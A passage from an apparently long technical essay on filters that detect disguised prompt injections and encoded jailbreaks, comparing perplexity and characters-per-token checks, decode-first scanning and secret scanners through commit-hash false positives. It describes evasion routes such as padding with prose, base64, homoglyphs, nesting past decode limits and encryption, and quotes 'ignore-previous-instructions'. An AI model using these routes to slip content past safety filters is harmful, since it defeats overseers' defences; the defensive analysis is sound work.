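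The sliding window would stop that attacker, but it would also flag nearly every hash, because a hash fills several windows however much prose surrounds it. Developers therefore have to choose between a filter that attackers can evade by adding prose and one that flags most identifiers. Jain and colleagues' filters had a milder version of this problem. Their windowed filter was harder to evade than the plain one, but it also blocked more harmless prompts.

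### How many alarms would be real

Suppose an agent system handles 10,000 tool outputs, of which 2,000 contain a hash or a random identifier and ten others contain a disguised attack. These proportions are assumptions, and a coding agent might see more identifiers and a customer-service agent fewer. Suppose also that the filter catches all ten attacks and flags 0.8% of the 7,990 outputs that contain neither, or about 64. The number of false alarms then depends mostly on how many of the 2,000 outputs with identifiers the filter flags.

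| Outputs with identifiers that the filter flags | Total alarms | Alarms that are real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 13.5% |
| One in ten | 274 | 3.6% |
| All | 2,074 | 0.5% |

In the last case, which is roughly what a sliding window would produce, only about one alarm in 200 is real. Stopping at every alarm would make the agent almost useless. If about 21% of harmless outputs raise an alarm, independently of one another, 90% of harmless sessions with ten outputs will contain at least one alarm. Even the first row may be optimistic, because it assumes the rest of the agent's data looks as ordinary as English prompts.

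The same alarm can be strong evidence of an attack in a chatbot and weak evidence in an agent. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. For English prompts, the filter catches nearly all disguised attacks and flags 0.8% of harmless prompts, so this ratio is about 125. In the last row of the table, it flags 2,064 of 9,990 harmless outputs, and the ratio falls to about 5. The attacks are just as easy to detect, but the case for treating text unlike language as a warning sign depends on such text being rare in ordinary use, and it is not rare in the output of an agent's tools.

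Someone who fears a catastrophe could still defend blocking. By the earlier calculation, blocking is worthwhile if a missed attack does more than about 206 times as much harm as a wrongful block. Many people would accept that a missed request for help with a biological weapon meets that threshold. It would be much harder to argue this for an injected instruction that makes a shopping agent recommend the wrong product. Alon and Kamfonas also note that the right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on how much mathematics, foreign text and odd symbols a system is likely to receive.

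### Anthropic's warning about Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, a help page for an older Claude model, warns users that its filters may react to commit hashes and to data written in base64, hexadecimal or another encoding. The filters screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A commit hash contains nothing about those subjects, but Anthropic explains that the filters are sensitive to patterns that may resemble jailbreak attempts or obfuscation.

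The page does not explain why the filters react this way, but their training may account for it. The developer version of Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* identifies them as Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes these as language models trained on artificial examples of harmful and harmless requests, which the developers varied extensively to cover more cases. If the harmful examples included many encoded requests and the harmless ones included few hashes, a classifier could learn that encoded-looking text predicts harm. This is a guess, since Anthropic has not published the mix of examples. It also has not said how often hashes triggered the filters.

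The page for ordinary users recommends adding text around the encoded data "to explain how and why it is used". If this works, the filter must be taking context into account, unlike a fixed limit on characters per token. But an attacker can also write an explanation, probably a convincing one. The page for developers instead suggests considering whether the data is essential, logging blocked requests to look for patterns, and retrying those requests on the older Sonnet 4.

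Neither piece of advice helps a coding agent much. The agent needs commit hashes to tell one change from another, so it cannot leave them out. No person writes the tool output, so no one has a chance to explain it. Git already prints the word "commit" before each hash in its standard log. A developer could describe the expected data in the system prompt, but according to both pages, long or complex system prompts can also trigger the filters.

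Anthropic's newer pages do not repeat the warning. Its help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 describes blocked requests by subject and does not mention hashes or encodings. Neither does *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which also covers Opus 5.5. Anthropic's developer guide to refusals, which also covers Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, lists five categories of refusal. Four are specific subjects, such as cybersecurity and biology, and the fifth is for other breaches of Anthropic's usage policy.

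Anthropic may have left out the warning because it fixed the problem. It could equally have decided not to tell attackers what triggers its filters, or that the warning was no longer worth the space. The newer filters still process plenty of hashes, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without published tests.

### Inspecting flagged text instead of blocking it

Defenders of the view can answer most of this well by pointing out that a warning sign need not lead to a block. In 2023, Jain and colleagues thought perplexity filtering was too heavy-handed by itself but could be valuable if the system passed suspicious prompts to other defences or used them to help identify malicious users.

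The faster first check is useful even when it flags every hash, because it reduces the number of outputs that need a slower second check. Suppose the second check catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless texts. Run on the 2,074 flagged outputs from the example, it would confirm nine attacks and wrongly flag about 21 harmless outputs, so about 30% of the final alarms would be real. Run on all 10,000 outputs, it would also catch nine attacks, but it would raise about a hundred false alarms, so only 8% of its alarms would be real. It would also have to run nearly five times as often.

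This depends on the second check being as reliable on strange text as on other text. A second filter trained on the same kind of prose as the first might make the same mistakes, in which case the extra step would achieve little. The second check has to do something the first doesn't, such as decode the string and judge the result. It also has to leave the data intact. Jain and colleagues suggest combining detection with paraphrasing, where another model rewrites a suspicious prompt to remove the gibberish suffix while keeping the meaning. That is reasonable for a user's question, but paraphrasing a commit hash would destroy it.

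Information about the user can also help. Anthropic says its work on reducing wrongful blocks for Opus 5 and 5.5 includes "factoring in a range of account trust signals". A base64 string from a long-standing software company is presumably less worrying than the same string from a new account with a history of blocked requests. Account signals would do little against prompt injection, though, because the person who planted the text is not the account holder.

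A developer can also change what counts as unusual. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) describes a network attack detector that uses a language model trained on normal logs. The detector measures the perplexity of each new log entry, given the entries before it, and flags any entry above a threshold. A routine log line might have an unusual format for a model trained on prose, but it would not for this one. The method assumes that attacks leave entries that differ from normal ones in vocabulary, syntax or order.

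Such a model could learn where a hash belongs in a line, but no amount of training would let it predict the digits of a new one. If an attacker replaced the hash with an English message in hexadecimal, the perplexity could go down, because lower-case letters in hexadecimal all begin with 6 or 7 and about half the digits in the message would be easy to guess. A filter that flags high perplexity would then be less likely to flag the message than the hash it replaced.

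Some text, such as random identifiers and encrypted messages, will also remain unreadable after any inspection. If the filter blocks whatever the second check cannot interpret, it will block the agent's identifiers again, but if it allows such text, it will let encrypted messages through too.

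## The case for decoding first and judging the result

A filter can decode a base64 string and judge the result, because encoding changes how content is represented without changing the content itself. The string might contain an ordinary picture or a request for malware. People who favour this approach say that judging the encoded string itself leads filters to flag harmless content because it looks odd and pass harmful content because it is unreadable.

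The difficulty with decoding first is telling whether a string is encoded at all. A commit hash, for example, passes the usual formal tests for base64 even though nobody encoded anything in it.

### What mail scanners and antivirus programs do

Email originally carried only plain text, so mail programs use two encodings, base64 and quoted-printable, for everything else. Spam filters therefore had to decode both. SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, does this and converts HTML to text before it applies its rules to the body of a message. It also replaces consecutive spaces and line breaks with a single space, so that a phrase split over two lines still matches. Some rules run on text that still has its HTML tags, but that text has also been decoded.

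Apache SpamAssassin also has a rule for message text "disguised using base64 encoding". Photos need base64 to travel by email, but short English messages usually don't, so the encoding is weak evidence to consider alongside the content.

Antivirus programs unpack much more. The open-source scanner ClamAV looks inside emails, archives, PDFs and Office documents by default, according to the manual for its settings, *clamd.conf*. If a ZIP archive contains a RAR archive, it also opens the RAR archive and scans the files inside.

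Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware* describes how attackers responded to scanners of this kind. At first, a scanner could recognise a malicious script by a fixed piece of text. Attackers split that text into parts that the script joined when it ran, and antivirus makers updated their scanners to join the parts. Attackers moved to base64, and most scanners began decoding it. Attackers then scrambled scripts with simple arithmetic on each byte, which scanners generally will not undo.

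However many layers of encoding a script has, the program that runs it eventually needs plain code. Microsoft moved the check to that point with its Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI), which lets the program request a scan of the code. Something similar works when an agent decodes a string with a command, because a filter can read the plain text in the tool output. It doesn't work if the model decodes the string itself, because the plain text may never appear outside the model.

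### A detector for agents that use tools

*Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection* (Shavit, 2026) applies the idea to agents. Its detector, RLM-JB, can check a user's prompt, a retrieved document or a tool's output. A main model runs the analysis as a program and calls other models to read pieces of the text.

The program first tidies the spacing, then checks whether the text is long enough and whether enough of its characters belong to the base64 alphabet. If the text passes both tests and decodes without an error, the later steps use the decoded version. Otherwise, they use the original. The formula tests the whole input, so a long record with one encoded field would probably fail, although Shavit also writes of finding encoded spans.

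RLM-JB then leaves text under 200 characters whole and splits longer text at paragraph breaks or, if it can't, into pieces of 1,200 characters. A model reads each piece and returns a verdict, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and the attack techniques it found. If the model judges any piece malicious, RLM-JB classifies the whole input as malicious.

Some fixed rules can still change the result. If the program decoded base64 and the models found nothing wrong, it searches the decoded bytes for words typical of jailbreaks and flags the input if it finds any. It also flags the input if the decoded text is hard to read.

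Shavit tested RLM-JB on 400 attacks in the style of AutoDAN, a program that evolves stealthy jailbreak prompts, and on 200 harmless prompts written by a language model.

| Model reading the pieces | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.0% | 2.0% |

GPT-5.2 caught only 59.6% of the attacks without the procedure. The figures for that comparison aren't quite consistent, because Shavit reports a false-positive rate of 1.67% but a precision of 100%, which would mean no false positives. Still, the gain is large enough that the procedure probably helped a good deal.

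It is much less clear that decoding helped. Shavit did not test the detector without the decoding step, and AutoDAN's prompts are mostly readable English, so the step may rarely have run. Splitting the text and reading every piece could account for most of the improvement. The harmless prompts also give little idea of how RLM-JB would treat logs and identifiers.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) tests a scanner for AI agents that make payments. The scanner caught instructions disguised with lookalike letters or invisible characters, but missed instructions in base64 and in URL encoding, which writes characters as percent signs followed by hexadecimal digits. The paper recommends decoding both before scanning.

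*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) measured the effect of removing the decoding step from a defence against encoded jailbreaks, using five filters protecting a Qwen model. A lower score means fewer attacks succeeded.

| Filter | Attack success with decoding | Without decoding |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL | 71 | 82 |
| WildGuard | 68 | 66 |
| Qwen3Guard | 68 | 64 |
| ThinkGuard | 81 | 68 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 78 | 58 |

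Decoding helped one filter, made little difference to two and hurt the other two. LlamaGuard-3 did worse because some attacks hid a request inside program code. It blocked the raw code but often passed the same request once the decoder had rewritten it as prose. A filter could avoid this by checking both versions and blocking if either looks harmful, though this would cause more false alarms.

### Why a commit hash decodes as base64

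The base64 alphabet consists of uppercase and lowercase letters, digits, the plus sign and the slash. A full commit hash is 40 characters long and uses only digits and the letters a to f, so every character in it is valid base64. Base64 works in groups of four characters, and 40 is a multiple of four. A decoder therefore accepts any full commit hash without an error and returns 30 bytes.

Gitleaks' *README.md*, the guide to Rice's secret scanner, shows a commit hash that begins with `cd52`. In base64 these four characters stand for the numbers 28, 29, 57 and 54. Writing each number as 6 bits and regrouping the bits into 8-bit bytes gives 113, 222 and 118. The first and last are the letters "q" and "v", but 222 lies outside ASCII, the 128 basic characters that cover ordinary English text. The whole hash decodes to 30 bytes, of which 21 lie outside ASCII and one is an invisible control character,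 so the output is noise even though the decoder worked correctly.

A decoder's success thus says very little about whether someone encoded a message, so the filter needs a second check on the result. The simplest is to ask whether the decoded bytes are printable text. For a hash this is almost perfectly reliable. A group of four random hexadecimal digits decodes to three ASCII bytes only if the first digit is a letter (6 chances in 16), the second is between 0 and 3 (4 in 16) and the third is one of eight particular digits (8 in 16). Together that makes 3 chances in 64. A 40-character hash has ten such groups, so the chance that all of them pass is

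(3/64)^10 ≈ 5 × 10^−14

or about one in 20 trillion. Short strings are riskier. Programs often abbreviate hashes, and an eight-character one has only two groups, so about one in 455 would decode to ASCII.

This is a good reason to set a minimum length. Gitleaks tries base64 decoding only on strings of at least 16 characters and hexadecimal only on strings of at least 32. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a filter with a far looser test that matches any four consecutive characters from the base64 alphabet. The word "password" matches, as does nearly every English sentence, so the filter relies on its later stages to handle the false matches.

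In Gitleaks, a short function in *base64.go* tries two versions of the base64 alphabet and returns nothing unless the result is printable ASCII. To save time, it skips strings that contain no digits and none of the four symbols base64 uses, because such strings are often long names in program code. According to a comment in the code, this misses about 1% of real base64 data. That is reasonable for a tool that looks for accidental leaks, but an attacker could reword a short message until its encoding contained no digits or symbols.

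A safety filter should look for more than printable text in the decoded bytes, because base64 often carries pictures and compressed files. Many file types begin with a fixed sequence of bytes, sometimes called a magic number, which software can look up. If the decoded bytes begin with the sequence for gzip, the filter can decompress them and continue, and if they begin with the sequence for a picture format, it can pass them to an image filter. The filter is unlikely to confuse these files with a hexadecimal hash, because gzip, PNG, ZIP and PDF files encoded in base64 begin with H, i, U and J respectively, and none of these is a hexadecimal digit.

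CyberChef, a data-analysis tool from the British intelligence agency GCHQ, combines several such checks. It tries every decoding whose pattern fits the data, then ranks the results. It looks for magic numbers and for valid UTF-8, the usual way of storing text in any language. It also measures entropy and compares byte frequencies with those of Wikipedia text in 38 languages, or 245 on request. Trying several decodings is especially important for hexadecimal strings, because a base64 decoder would turn English text written in hexadecimal into noise.

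If no decoding passes the second check, the filter should discard the decoded bytes and judge the original string as if it had never tried to decode it. Gitleaks does this. RLM-JB instead treats unreadable output as a sign of attack. The command `git rev-parse HEAD` prints only one commit hash, which would pass the base64 tests, decode to noise and be flagged with a confidence of at least 75 if it meets the minimum length. Shavit does not clearly state that minimum. If it is 200 characters, one hash is too short to test, but a list of five or more is long enough.

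### Normalizing single characters

Unicode normalization applies the same idea to single characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often has more than one way to write what looks like the same character. The letter "é" can be one character, or an "e" followed by a separate accent. Unicode also has a set of wide Latin letters for use beside Chinese and Japanese text. An attacker can write a forbidden word in wide letters, and a filter that looks for the ordinary spelling will miss it.

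*Data interference* (2025) describes Unicode's four standard procedures for removing such differences. Two merge only fully equivalent characters, such as the two forms of "é". The other two also replace variants, such as wide letters, with the ordinary ones. None handles homoglyphs, which are different characters that look alike. Unicode keeps the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" separate because they belong to different alphabets. A filter therefore needs its own table of lookalikes.

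*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text that cleans its input in several steps. It first replaces lookalike characters using a table, then converts curly quotation marks and dashes to plain ones. It then applies a Unicode procedure and removes accents, deletes invisible formatting characters, and collapses repeated spaces. This cleaning helped when applied only to the text being examined. Applying it to the training data as well removed the disguised examples that the detector would have learned from.

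Running this sequence twice gives the same result as running it once, so normalization needs no depth limit. It also avoids the ambiguity of base64, since an ordinary "a" stays an "a" and a commit hash does not change. But it can damage real text. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) warns that some invisible characters are necessary in Indian scripts and in emojis made of several parts, and recommends removing only the patterns that hidden messages use. The damage matters less if the filter normalizes a copy and gives the agent the original.

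### Undoing obfuscated JavaScript at Google

Program code can hide text in ways that no standard decoder recognises. Obfuscator.IO, the tool malware developers most often use to disguise JavaScript, moves a program's strings into a table and replaces each one with a calculation that fetches it. *CASCADE* (Jiang, Kovuri and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google reverses this by combining the language model Gemini with compiler techniques.

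In their simplified example, a program prints "Hello World!". The disguised version keeps "log", the name of the printing command, at position 8 of the table and "Hello World!" at position 12. When the program starts, a loop rotates the table until a calculation on its contents gives the expected result, which here takes seven steps. The program then looks up items 438 and 442, and a function subtracts 437 from each to get positions 1 and 5. A scanner that only reads the code won't find either string in the line that uses them.

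CASCADE undoes this in three steps. Gemini finds the pieces of code that hold, rotate and read the table, and returns only their locations. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, then executes those pieces. Finally, the compiler part replaces each calculation in the rest of the program with the string it produces.

Jiang and colleagues tested the system on about 3,000 ordinary JavaScript files, each disguised at four levels of difficulty. Gemini gave an answer for 11,655 of 11,740 disguised files, and 99.56% of the answers were correct. Most of the other 85 files were too long for it. In a separate test of the later steps, 98.93% of files finished within 60 seconds without crashing. The system recovered an average of 945 strings per file in 2.3 seconds, and about 2,500 in 5.2 seconds at the hardest level.

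The 98.93% figure measures how often the process finished, not whether every string was right. But Jiang and colleagues designed the system to make mistakes unlikely. They do not let Gemini write the restored code, because a language model tends to produce the most likely text. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to restore a program that prints "world hello", it answered "hello world", even though its reasoning had the correct order. A filter that relied on the model's version would therefore judge text that was not in the program.

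Google uses CASCADE in production to look for malicious JavaScript, and it can scan millions of files a day. A check that takes less compute first picks out files that Obfuscator.IO seems to have produced, so Gemini processes only a small share of the total. CASCADE restores only strings disguised by that tool, and others must judge the result. As *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) points out, the compiler step restores the original strings regardless of their content, so a misleading name in the original program would probably come back intact.

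### Nested layers, size limits and delay

An attacker can encode a message several times. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* recommends decoding repeatedly until nothing changes, and scanning again after every round. Gitleaks works in much the same way: its *decoder.go* replaces each encoded piece with its decoded value, keeps the surrounding text, and passes the result on for another round. The surrounding text helps because a decoded string is more informative next to the word "password" than alone. Decoding is off by default in Gitleaks, but Rice writes in *Introducing Betterleaks, an open source secrets scanner by the author of Gitleaks* that its successor handles two or three layers by default.

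The number of decoding rounds needs a limit, but attackers can easily exceed almost any limit because each layer of base64 makes a text only one third longer. ClamAV's default limit is 17 levels, and a 100-character instruction wrapped 17 times would be only about 13,000 characters.

Compressed files are a bigger danger to the filter itself. Base64 always shrinks when decoded, but the compression method behind ZIP and gzip can shrink a long run of identical bytes about a thousandfold, so a one-megabyte file can expand to a gigabyte. Attackers use these files, called zip bombs, to exhaust a scanner's memory. ClamAV's default settings limit scans to 100 megabytes per file, 400 megabytes of unpacked data, 10,000 files per archive and two minutes of scanning.

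A filter built on a language model would need much lower limits. A small filter's 512-token window holds about 2,460 characters of prose, as noted earlier, so one megabyte of decompressed text would fill it about 400 times.

Decoding takes little time, and Gitleaks' guide describes the increase in scanning time as minimal. Most of the delay comes from the models that read the decoded result. RLM-JB took up to three times as long with GPT-5 as the simpler setup did with GPT-5.2, which could be too slow for an agent that checks every command's output. Shavit suggests running a light detector first and using the full procedure only for risky inputs.

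A filter also needs a rule for data that exceeds its limits. By default, ClamAV raises no alert for a file that exceeds its limits, though an operator can turn alerts on. Passing such data without an alert would be a poor default for an agent, because anyone who learned the limit could hide a message one layer past it. Ordinary software seldom nests data in many layers, so a filter could hold back data that exceeds the limit without stopping much legitimate work.

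### Unknown encodings and encrypted data

A filter can only undo encodings it knows or can guess. CyberChef's intensive mode tries 255 simple ways of scrambling bytes and seven ways of rotating their bits. That makes 262 attempts for every candidate, or about 18 million for three layers if it followed every path. An attacker can defeat this search by using a slightly longer scrambling key.

Supporters of decoding can reply that the model has to decode the message too. If an attacker invents a cipher, the model will usually need an explanation of how to read it, and a filter can look for that explanation in the surrounding text. This reply is weaker for unusual encodings that the model learned in training but the filter's developer left out.

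The filter can only pass or block encrypted data. ClamAV passes encrypted archives and documents by default and offers separate alerts for each. A company that never expects encrypted attachments can reasonably turn those alerts on. An agent's filter that blocked encrypted data would also block random identifiers.

If one encrypted instruction arrived alongside the 2,000 outputs with identifiers in the earlier example, blocking them all would be worthwhile only if missing that instruction did more than 2,000 times as much harm as wrongly blocking one output.

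The encrypted instruction also does nothing until something decrypts it. Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026) found in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation and Encryption* that language models did well at recovering hidden addresses from base64 but much worse when the addresses were encrypted, even with the key in the same program. An agent would therefore usually have to run a decryption command, which a filter could check along with its output. This makes passing encrypted data safer than passing an encoding that the model can read but the filter cannot.

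## The case for identifying the kind of data first

A commit hash, a random password and an encrypted message can all remain unreadable after a filter tries to decode them. They need different treatment, because the hash is harmless, the password must not leak, and the encrypted message may need a closer look. Some people therefore want a filter to identify each string's kind before scoring it, and to keep a separate rule for each kind.

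The earlier calculation supports identifying the kind of data first, because both the chance that an item is harmful and the harm from missing it depend on the kind of data. A real hash has practically no chance of being harmful, so there is no good reason to block it. A code comment is about as likely to be harmful as other text by the same author. With a password, the harm depends on where the string goes next, so blocking the tool output that contains it may not be the right response.

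Secret scanners are the most developed example of this approach. Most strings in code that look like credentials are something else, so a scanner has to tell them apart. In *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023) tested nine scanners on SecretBench, a collection of 97,479 strings that 761 search patterns had picked out of 818 public code repositories. Manual review found only 15,084 real secrets among them. The largest category contains 66,690 strings, made up of random strings and harmless identifiers such as commit hashes. Over 99% of the strings in this category are not secrets, and these account for about 80% of all the false candidates in SecretBench.

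### Patterns, a statistic and a list of exceptions

A typical scanner works in three stages. First, it uses regular expressions, which are compact descriptions of sets of strings, to find candidate secrets. GitHub's *Clearer names for secret scanning detector types* (2026) distinguishes provider secrets, which a particular service issues, from generic secrets, which belong to no provider. Provider secrets are easier to detect because many have a fixed prefix, length or checksum. A generic secret, such as a database password, has no fixed form, so its pattern has to be loose. The part of Gitleaks' generic rule that captures the value accepts any 10 to 150 letters, digits, underscores, dots, equals signs and hyphens, which can include a commit hash or a long file name.

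The second stage scores each candidate with a statistic, traditionally entropy. Gitleaks drops generic candidates that score below 3.5 bits per character. The third stage removes candidates that contain common English words or come from files that the scanner's developers consider safe. Rice gives the example of `go.sum`, where Go projects list checksums of the packages they use. The file is mostly hashes, so scanning it would produce many false alarms and hardly any secrets.

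Small details can cause errors even in the first stage. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) kept the credentials the same and changed only the character that followed them. Gitleaks rejected the match for eight of sixteen characters that commonly follow a credential in real code. In another experiment, one of the study's three scanners found all of the AWS keys when the matching secret key was nearby but none when they stood alone. The study does not rank the tools because the differences between them were not statistically significant.

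### Why entropy fails on short strings

Gitleaks' 3.5-bit entropy threshold rules out a password like "mcjrx4", one of Rice's examples, because no six-character string can score above 2.58 bits. A string needs at least twelve different characters to reach 3.5 bits (2^3.5 ≈ 11.3), so the threshold excludes every shorter password, however random it is.

Even twelve characters are often too few. If one character occurs twice, the score drops from 3.58 to 3.42 bits, so a twelve-character password passes only if all its characters differ. Only about a third of passwords made of twelve random letters and digits meet that condition, and the threshold would discard the rest.

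A scanner with a 3.5-bit threshold also sorts hexadecimal strings the wrong way round, usually discarding a random 16-digit key and keeping a 40-digit commit hash. Such keys average about 3.2 bits, because some of the sixteen symbols will normally repeat and others will be missing. Commit hashes average about 3.7 bits, because the symbols even out more over 40 digits.

Rice found that the real secrets in a large labelled collection tended to have lower entropy than the strings that were not secrets. This can happen because ordinary text, such as a long file path or a run of words, uses many different letters. High entropy in this collection was therefore, if anything, a sign that a string was harmless.

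### Characters per token on CredData

Rice proposed using characters per token instead, as a Gitleaks user called DmitriyAlergant had suggested. He tested the idea on CredData, a collection of real and false secrets from public repositories, by applying two rules to every labelled string. One rule treated a string as a secret if it had fewer than 2.5 characters per token, and the other did so if its entropy was above 3.5 bits.

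Researchers in this field usually report precision, the share of flagged strings that are real secrets, and recall, which is another name for the detection rate. They often combine the two in an F1 score, which is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The first four rows of the table show how well each rule sorted the labelled strings. The last three come from Betterleaks, Rice's successor to Gitleaks, which had to find the secrets in the code by itself.

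| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 21.1% | 70.4% | 0.325 |
| Characters per token | 57.3% | 98.6% | 0.725 |
| Entropy and a word filter | 76.6% | 67.1% | 0.715 |
| Characters per token and a word filter | 80.4% | 95.8% | 0.874 |
| Betterleaks with entropy | 89.1% | 68.7% | 0.776 |
| Betterleaks with characters per token | 86.3% | 87.6% | 0.870 |
| Betterleaks with both | 91.3% | 87.3% | 0.892 |

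Entropy alone did about as well as flagging every string. In the test of the complete tool, 22% of the labelled strings were real secrets, so flagging every string would have had a precision of about 22%. Entropy wrongly flagged about 28,000 strings and missed about 3,000 secrets, while characters per token wrongly flagged 7,894 strings and missed 149 secrets.

The word filter discards any string that contains more than one word of four or more letters. When combined with characters per token, it removed about two thirds of the false positives but also discarded 308 real secrets. It helped entropy even more, raising precision from 21% to 77%, so most of the resulting precision came from a simple list of English words. Entropy still has some use as a second check, since Betterleaks produced about 700 fewer false positives when it also applied a low entropy cutoff to generic secrets.

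A better statistic also allows looser patterns. Gitleaks' generic rule excludes some of the characters in the password "U@kkf8fo!!" because allowing them would also let in email and web addresses. The password takes seven tokens for its ten characters, so the later filter could detect it if the pattern let it through. The extra computing time hardly matters, since counting tokens took about 12 microseconds per string, compared with 5 for entropy, and Rice says that scanners spend most of their time on the regular expressions.

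The 98.6% recall is an upper limit, because Rice tested the rule on strings already picked out and labelled. The complete tool, which first had to find its own candidates, reached about 87%. A scanner can miss a secret before it applies the statistic. For example, the six-character password has 1.5 characters per token, well below the cutoff, but Gitleaks' generic rule doesn't match strings shorter than ten characters.

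Rice also has a stake in the result, since he maintains Betterleaks and runs secret scanning at Aikido, a company that sells security software. He couldn't get CredData's own benchmarking script to work, so he had Claude write another, which he published. He thinks some of the labels in CredData are wrong and that the F1 scores could be off by about 0.05 either way. Betterleaks' lead over CredSweeper, a scanner by the makers of CredData that scores 0.85, is about that large. The gap between entropy and characters per token is much larger, so that comparison, which is the most relevant to filters, probably holds.

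The rule misses passwords that resemble language. Rice mentions "password123" and "chibearsfan123", which tokenizers split into a few long pieces. The rule also misses passphrases made of ordinary words for the same reason.

### One score with several meanings

Zychlinski and Kainan's filter and Betterleaks use almost the same test, which measures characters per token. The filter flags text that scores below about 2.9 as a disguised attack, and Betterleaks flags a string that scores below 2.5 as a likely credential. A commit hash scores about 1.6, below both thresholds, but is neither an attack nor a credential. A low score shows only that a string is unlike the text the tokenizer learned from. Whether it is a problem depends on what the string is.

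Discarding strings that contain words makes sense for a secret scanner but not for a prompt-injection filter. The released version of Betterleaks discards any candidate containing a word of five or more letters. For candidates under twelve characters, it also lowers the cutoff to 2.1 if they contain a word of at least three letters. These rules suit a scanner because random keys rarely contain words. But Betterleaks would also discard a file name such as "ignore-previous-instructions" as harmless, even though a prompt-injection filter should look for exactly those words.

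The best argument for identifying the data first is that no single threshold on characters per token works for credentials, encoded attacks and hashes, because their scores overlap. Once the filter has identified a string as a commit hash, the score adds no information, but a low score for a sentence that a person wrote is surprising and worth investigating.

A random key and a hash both have few characters per token and no words, so Betterleaks' filter would keep both as possible credentials. Telling them apart requires context from outside the string, such as a variable called `api_key` or the word "commit" in front.

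### What context adds

Independent tests show that patterns and entropy are not enough. Basak and colleagues compared nine tools in 2023. GitHub's scanner had the highest precision, 75%, followed by Gitleaks with 46% and an unnamed commercial tool with 25%. Gitleaks had the highest recall, 88%, while GitHub's was at most 52%. No tool combined high precision with high recall. The researchers reviewed the false positives by hand and attributed them to generic patterns and ineffective use of entropy. The tools have changed since then, but generic patterns are still the difficult part.

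Rice considers it lazy, expensive and slow to ask a language model to find secrets by itself, but he doesn't object to using one after detection. Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*. They used the 761 patterns behind SecretBench to find candidates, then had a language model classify each one using a 200-character window of surrounding code. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.84 with no examples in the prompt and 0.94 with several. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.985 after training on SecretBench.

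Half the candidates in the GPT-4o test were real secrets, compared with about 15% in SecretBench as a whole. With examples in its prompt, GPT-4o had a precision of 93% and wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless strings. With the same error rates on SecretBench's original mix, its precision would be about 72%. The trained model's score may also be too high, because only 4,457 of SecretBench's 15,084 secrets are distinct. If copies of the same secret ended up in both the training and the test data, the model could have been tested on secrets it had already seen.

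Rahman and colleagues also asked the models to name the type of each real secret, which is closer to what a filter with a rule for each kind of data would need. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.96 for private keys but only 0.14 for generic secrets, and it recognised none of the few usernames. After training, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was right 98.2% of the time. A developer who wants to sort data by kind should probably train a small model rather than rely on a general one.

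GitHub's password scanner developed in a similar way. According to GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI*, the first version used GPT-3.5-Turbo and did reasonably well on hand-picked test cases, but "would fail spectacularly in some customer repositories". The model had trouble with file types and structures that are rare in ordinary code, which would also matter for an agent reading unfamiliar machine-generated data. GitHub improved the prompts and models, and stopped scanning media files and files with "test", "mock" or "spec" in their path. False positives fell by 94% in some organisations.

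A later version looks at how the program uses a value. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes a step that checks, for example, whether the code stores a string in a variable and later passes it to a database or puts it in an authentication header. A random UUID can look like a key, but programs don't normally log in with one. GitHub tested the step on alarms that customers had confirmed were false, and it removed 75.76% of them. Because the test included only false alarms, it didn't measure how many real secrets the step would also remove.

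GitHub reports another test in *How to evaluate LLMs before production*. False positives fell by 95% on a test dataset, while recall stayed within a limit that GitHub set in advance but does not state. One recurring error showed that context can mislead a classifier even when nobody intends it to. The model sometimes judged the wrong string. If the value in question had an unremarkable name and a nearby variable was called `example_token`, the model might explain convincingly why the nearby variable was harmless.

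In October 2026 GitHub replaced the large language model with a small classifier that reads code but doesn't generate any. Its inputs are the candidate's file path, its suspected type, the names of variables and the surrounding text. *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the median scan after a push, or upload of new code, takes 86% less time and that running the model costs over 98% less. The classifier judges a batch of candidates in under two milliseconds, according to *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* (Pogorelec, 2026). GitHub can therefore also use it to block a push before the secret enters the project's history. An agent's filter has to be fast too, because it runs between one step and the next.

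In *GitHub’s model for secret detection*, Ozturkler and Fu (2026) use the term "hard negatives" for strings, such as build identifiers and file hashes, that match a credential pattern but are not usable credentials. GitHub's developers trained the classifier on these strings rather than adding a rule to exclude each kind, because every exception might also hide a real secret. Where they had too few real examples, they wrote artificial ones of checksums, public keys and test data. They also made sure that no string appeared in both the training set and the test set. A developer whose safety filter reacts to commit hashes could also train it on hard negatives.

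### When the kind is not enough

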